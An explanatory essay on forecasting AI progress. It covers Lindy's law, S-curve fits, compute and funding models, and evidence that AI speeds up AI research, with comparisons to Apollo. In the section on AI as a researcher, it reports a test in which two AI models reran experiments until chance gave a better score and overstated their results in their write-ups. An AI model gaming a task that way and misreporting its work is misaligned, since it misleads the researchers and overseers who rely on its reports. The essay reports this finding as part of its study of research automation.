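Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, answers sceptics who invoke the popular slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. Alexander agrees that they do. The airspeed record, for example, rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But that doesn't establish when a trend will level off, and people who have predicted a date have often been much too early. UN demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to stall.

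Alexander's main example is a curve that a team from the Wharton business school fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026, apparently in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). That paper splits AI progress into two S-curves, one for basic models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. It finds that growth in the first began to slow just after September 2024, projects that the second will soon follow, and concludes that capabilities will plateau in the near future. According to Alexander, the next model released did not fit the forecast. One model cannot show that a plateau will never come, but it is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its steep part, because curves with very different ceilings look almost the same until growth slows.

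Alexander therefore asks critics either to model the causes of AI progress or to accept a default for trends they do not understand. The default is Lindy's law, the rule that a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds to think they have arrived at any special point in the trend's life, so the share already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Take a trend that has lasted *T* years. It ends within the next *t* years only if the share already over is more than *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the chance of that is

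*t*/(*T* + *t*).

When *t* equals *T* this comes to one half, so the median forecast is for the trend to last as long again as it already has. The median is the right average because the formula allows for a few extremely long-lived trends, which make the mean infinite.

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so in 2026 *T* is 7, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent. In July 1969, 11.8 years after Sputnik, the same calculation would have given spaceflight a 3.4/15.2 chance, also 22 per cent, of its trend ending by the last Moon landing 3.4 years later. The chance of the trend lasting until 2000 was about 28 per cent. A forecaster using Lindy's law would thus have doubted the grander visions of 2000 but would not have predicted that the programme would stop almost at once.

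These figures depend heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in July 1969 | Chance of ending by December 1972 | Chance of lasting to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | 65.6 years | 5% | 68% |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | 11.8 years | 22% | 28% |
| Kennedy's commitment, May 1961 | 8.2 years | 29% | 21% |

Cegłowski's engineer, who had watched aircraft improve all his life, would have used something like the first row. The estimate for AI also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Counting from 2017, which Alexander mentions as another possible start, lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22 to 18 per cent. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, raises it to about 55 per cent. The formula doesn't specify which start is right, so a forecaster can get almost any answer by redefining the trend.

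Alexander recommends the rule for conditions of "true ignorance" and says that understanding what drives a trend works better. In his airspeed example, an engineer could have calculated the limit of the fastest engines, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind. Forecasters in 1969 could have made a similar judgement about the Moon. NASA's budget was already shrinking and the United States had won the race against the Soviet Union, so they had good reason to put the chance of an early end well above 22 per cent. For AI, Alexander reports that forecasters who study the causes think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres, which will need funding.

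## Does AI progress depend on a funding surge as Apollo did?

Alexander asked sceptics to model the causes of AI progress instead of assuming that the trend must end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the most expensive cause, compute, which is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. From 2019 to 2025, compute grew exponentially and the time horizon of AI models on software tasks doubled about every seven months. The paper examines how growth in the time horizon would change if compute growth slowed.

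### A model of the dependence

In their model, a developer uses some of its compute to train models and the rest to run experiments. Researchers learn from the experiments how to get more capability from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Let *C* be training compute, *E* experimental compute, and *A* a multiplier for the quality of the methods, so that doubling *A* is worth as much as doubling *C*. The time horizon depends on *A* times *C*, and the methods improve at the rate

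growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ / *A*^β.

More experiments speed up progress, while dividing by *A*^β allows for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate can hold steady only if *A*^β rises as fast as *E*^λ, so *A* ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

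Here γ measures how much the horizon gains from training compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same methods lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Better methods can't make up for the missing compute, because finding them takes compute too.

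Suppose an AI can do 8-hour tasks and its developer wants it to do 167-hour tasks, about a month's work for one person. That is a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings, which would take 31 months at seven months per doubling and 61 months at fourteen.

They based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed steady growth after that. Under those projections, the company's compute grows close to its past trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 by simple extrapolation. For an 80 per cent success rate the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that rate later and so more of the progress has to happen while compute is growing slowly.

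They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on log-log axes should form a straight line with the same slope for both families. The results nearly fit this pattern over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the line flattened slightly at the top. When they let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They do not consider the test decisive, and it does not address whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

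The model's most disputable assumption is that compute is the only input to research, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more hardware. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But this result depends on research labour growing that slowly. By their figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year for the horizon to keep growing at its old pace. No company could hire people that fast, but AI might supply the labour.

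### Time horizons since the projection

The projected slowdown does not begin until about 2028, so nobody can check it yet, but newer data can test whether time horizons grow in proportion to compute. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimates a time horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 (released August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026), which is a doubling about every three months. Estimates based on more models show slightly slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, while Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives 4 months as his own estimate and 4.5 as a colleague's.

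A 4-month doubling time means the horizon is growing 1.75 times as fast as before. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from, say, fourfold to elevenfold a year, but it stayed far below that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses by a research group that tracks the AI industry, spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys more compute each year, but not enough to make up the difference.

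Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. This change of method is the likely reason for the acceleration, so progress can speed up without a matching increase in spending. But progress might not survive a cut in spending, since developers found and scaled up the new method while their compute was growing quickly.

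The faster growth has also brought the milestones closer. The dates below assume a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, which is a rough estimate because METR had few tasks that long.

| Doubling time | Time from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks | Date of 167-hour tasks, from 12 hours in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 31 months | Spring 2028 |
| 14 months | 61 months | Mid-2030 |

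Even if growth had immediately dropped to the slowest of these rates, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability about three years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues projected.

### The size of the surge

The total supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading developers' spending on it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant.

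The developers' use of compute can grow faster than total AI compute for a while because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably goes to other uses. But if they use 30 per cent of the total now, and their use quadruples every year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in less than three years.

Large technology companies pay for most of this hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October, their plans for 2026 totaled about $740 billion, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a figure of over $1 trillion for 2027.

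Worldwide AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. That is about 3 per cent of American GDP, or a little under 1 per cent of the world's. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.75 per cent of American GDP in 1966. Relative to the American economy, AI spending is therefore about four times as large as NASA's peak budget, although some of the money comes from other countries.

Spending on this scale cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. If investment grows 1.8-fold a year and the computing power it buys grows 2.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. To quadruple the supply of computing power every year, investors would have to almost triple their spending annually. Starting from $1 trillion, they would spend about $8 trillion two years later, roughly a quarter of American GDP. AI could perhaps make the economy grow fast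 enough to afford that, but forecasters who rely on this growth need to state that assumption.

### Who pays, and who can stop

Apollo had a single customer, whereas AI companies sell to millions who pay every month, and better models attract more of them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) describes a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more compute.

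Unlike Apollo, Anthropic had customers who were paying for nearly all of its operations by the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its operating loss was $567 million, about 3 per cent of revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

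Anthropic needs rapid growth to continue for some time to meet its spending commitments. These total about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

A comment on *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* argues that AI revenue could level off if AI only assists professionals. Five million programmers or lawyers paying $20,000 a year each would bring in $100 billion, and the commenter thought it would be hard to find much more. The commenter expected such markets to start filling up between 2026 and 2028 unless AI became truly autonomous. Anthropic and OpenAI together already earn more than $100 billion a year, although from many kinds of work.

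Having several funders protects AI from the kind of decision that ended Apollo, because if one company gives up, its rivals can take over its chips, staff and customers. But the funders depend on one another. Amazon, for example, builds data centres for Anthropic and relies on it to keep paying for them. A general loss of confidence could therefore hit most of the funders at once. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Long contracts will keep some of the money flowing after investors lose interest, but they also make it harder for a company to survive a drop in revenue.

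The developers themselves still need outside capital. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the amount they receive is growing 2.2- to 3.5-fold a year, and names capital as a possible constraint. Investors can reconsider their funding at any time, whereas Congress reconsidered NASA's budget once a year.

### AI as a researcher

AI now does a good deal of the work of AI research, whereas rockets could not help design later rockets. If AI does enough of this work, progress might continue after spending stops growing.

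The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

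The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

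Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the figure is too high. METR ruled out training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so ten times the labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, but ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. Once he counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, AI researchers increase the value of compute and do not reduce the need for it.

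In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's result as a sign that advanced AI is much closer than most forecasters thought. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. On her figures, doubling the overall pace of research would have required AI to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive, because their labour is only one input. AI's help would also have to keep growing to hold that pace, since researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. She thinks it could keep growing, because better AI would speed up research further.

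Epoch AI tested how well AI can do research on its own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that probably knew the published technique still failed to match it.

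These findings are compatible, because people at Anthropic choose the questions and check the answers, while Epoch AI's models worked alone. AI can double the pace of a well-funded laboratory without being able to replace it. Epoch AI also tested only one research problem, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The evidence so far is that AI increases how much research each dollar produces, but nobody has shown that it could keep up the pace without more funding.

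### What a cut would leave behind

NASA lost the ability to send people to the Moon when it stopped buying Saturn Vs, because each landing used up a rocket. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy and run for years without paying for the training again. Running it still costs money for electricity and chips, and a company might withdraw a service that loses money.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that decline comes from research that a funding cut would slow. Still, today's AI capabilities would probably remain in wide use if the funding surge ended, whereas the end of Apollo left two rockets unused.

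Progress would not necessarily stop if spending stayed flat. Suppose a dollar continued to buy 1.4 times as much compute each year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute had been growing fourfold a year and the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 7 months, that doubling time would lengthen to about 29 months. Going from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks would then take more than ten years instead of two and a half.

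### Reaching the goal first

Apollo landed people on the Moon before its money ran out, and the forecasts that failed were about what would come afterwards, such as Moon bases. AI developers might likewise build the advanced AI they are aiming for before their funding surge ends. If they do, the end of the surge would not prove forecasts of that AI wrong.

Some forecasters expect them to have time. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI so useful that a developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up was mid-2028, and his colleague's was mid-2030. In November their group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier again. Unless governments or companies deliberately slow development, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, which is before the slowdown in OpenAI's planned compute.

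Reaching the goal could also matter more for AI than it did for Apollo. The Moon landing did not make a Moon base cheaper, but AI that could do research might reduce the cost of the next advance or earn the money to pay for it. On the other hand, Apollo's engineers knew roughly how powerful a rocket they needed, while nobody knows how much compute it takes to build AI that can replace a researcher. If the amount is slightly more than developers can afford by 2029, they will approach it slowly.

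That possibility is the main argument for later dates. In Whitfill and colleagues' projection, more demanding milestones are delayed longer. Someone who thinks that advanced AI must complete month-long tasks reliably, rather than half the time, would have to add years to a forecast based on extrapolation. The rapid progress since 2025 reduces these delays but does not remove them. If AI can do month-long tasks when compute growth slows, it will still need another 3.6 doublings to reach tasks that take a person a year. Those doublings would take about two years at seven months each, or about four years at fourteen months each.
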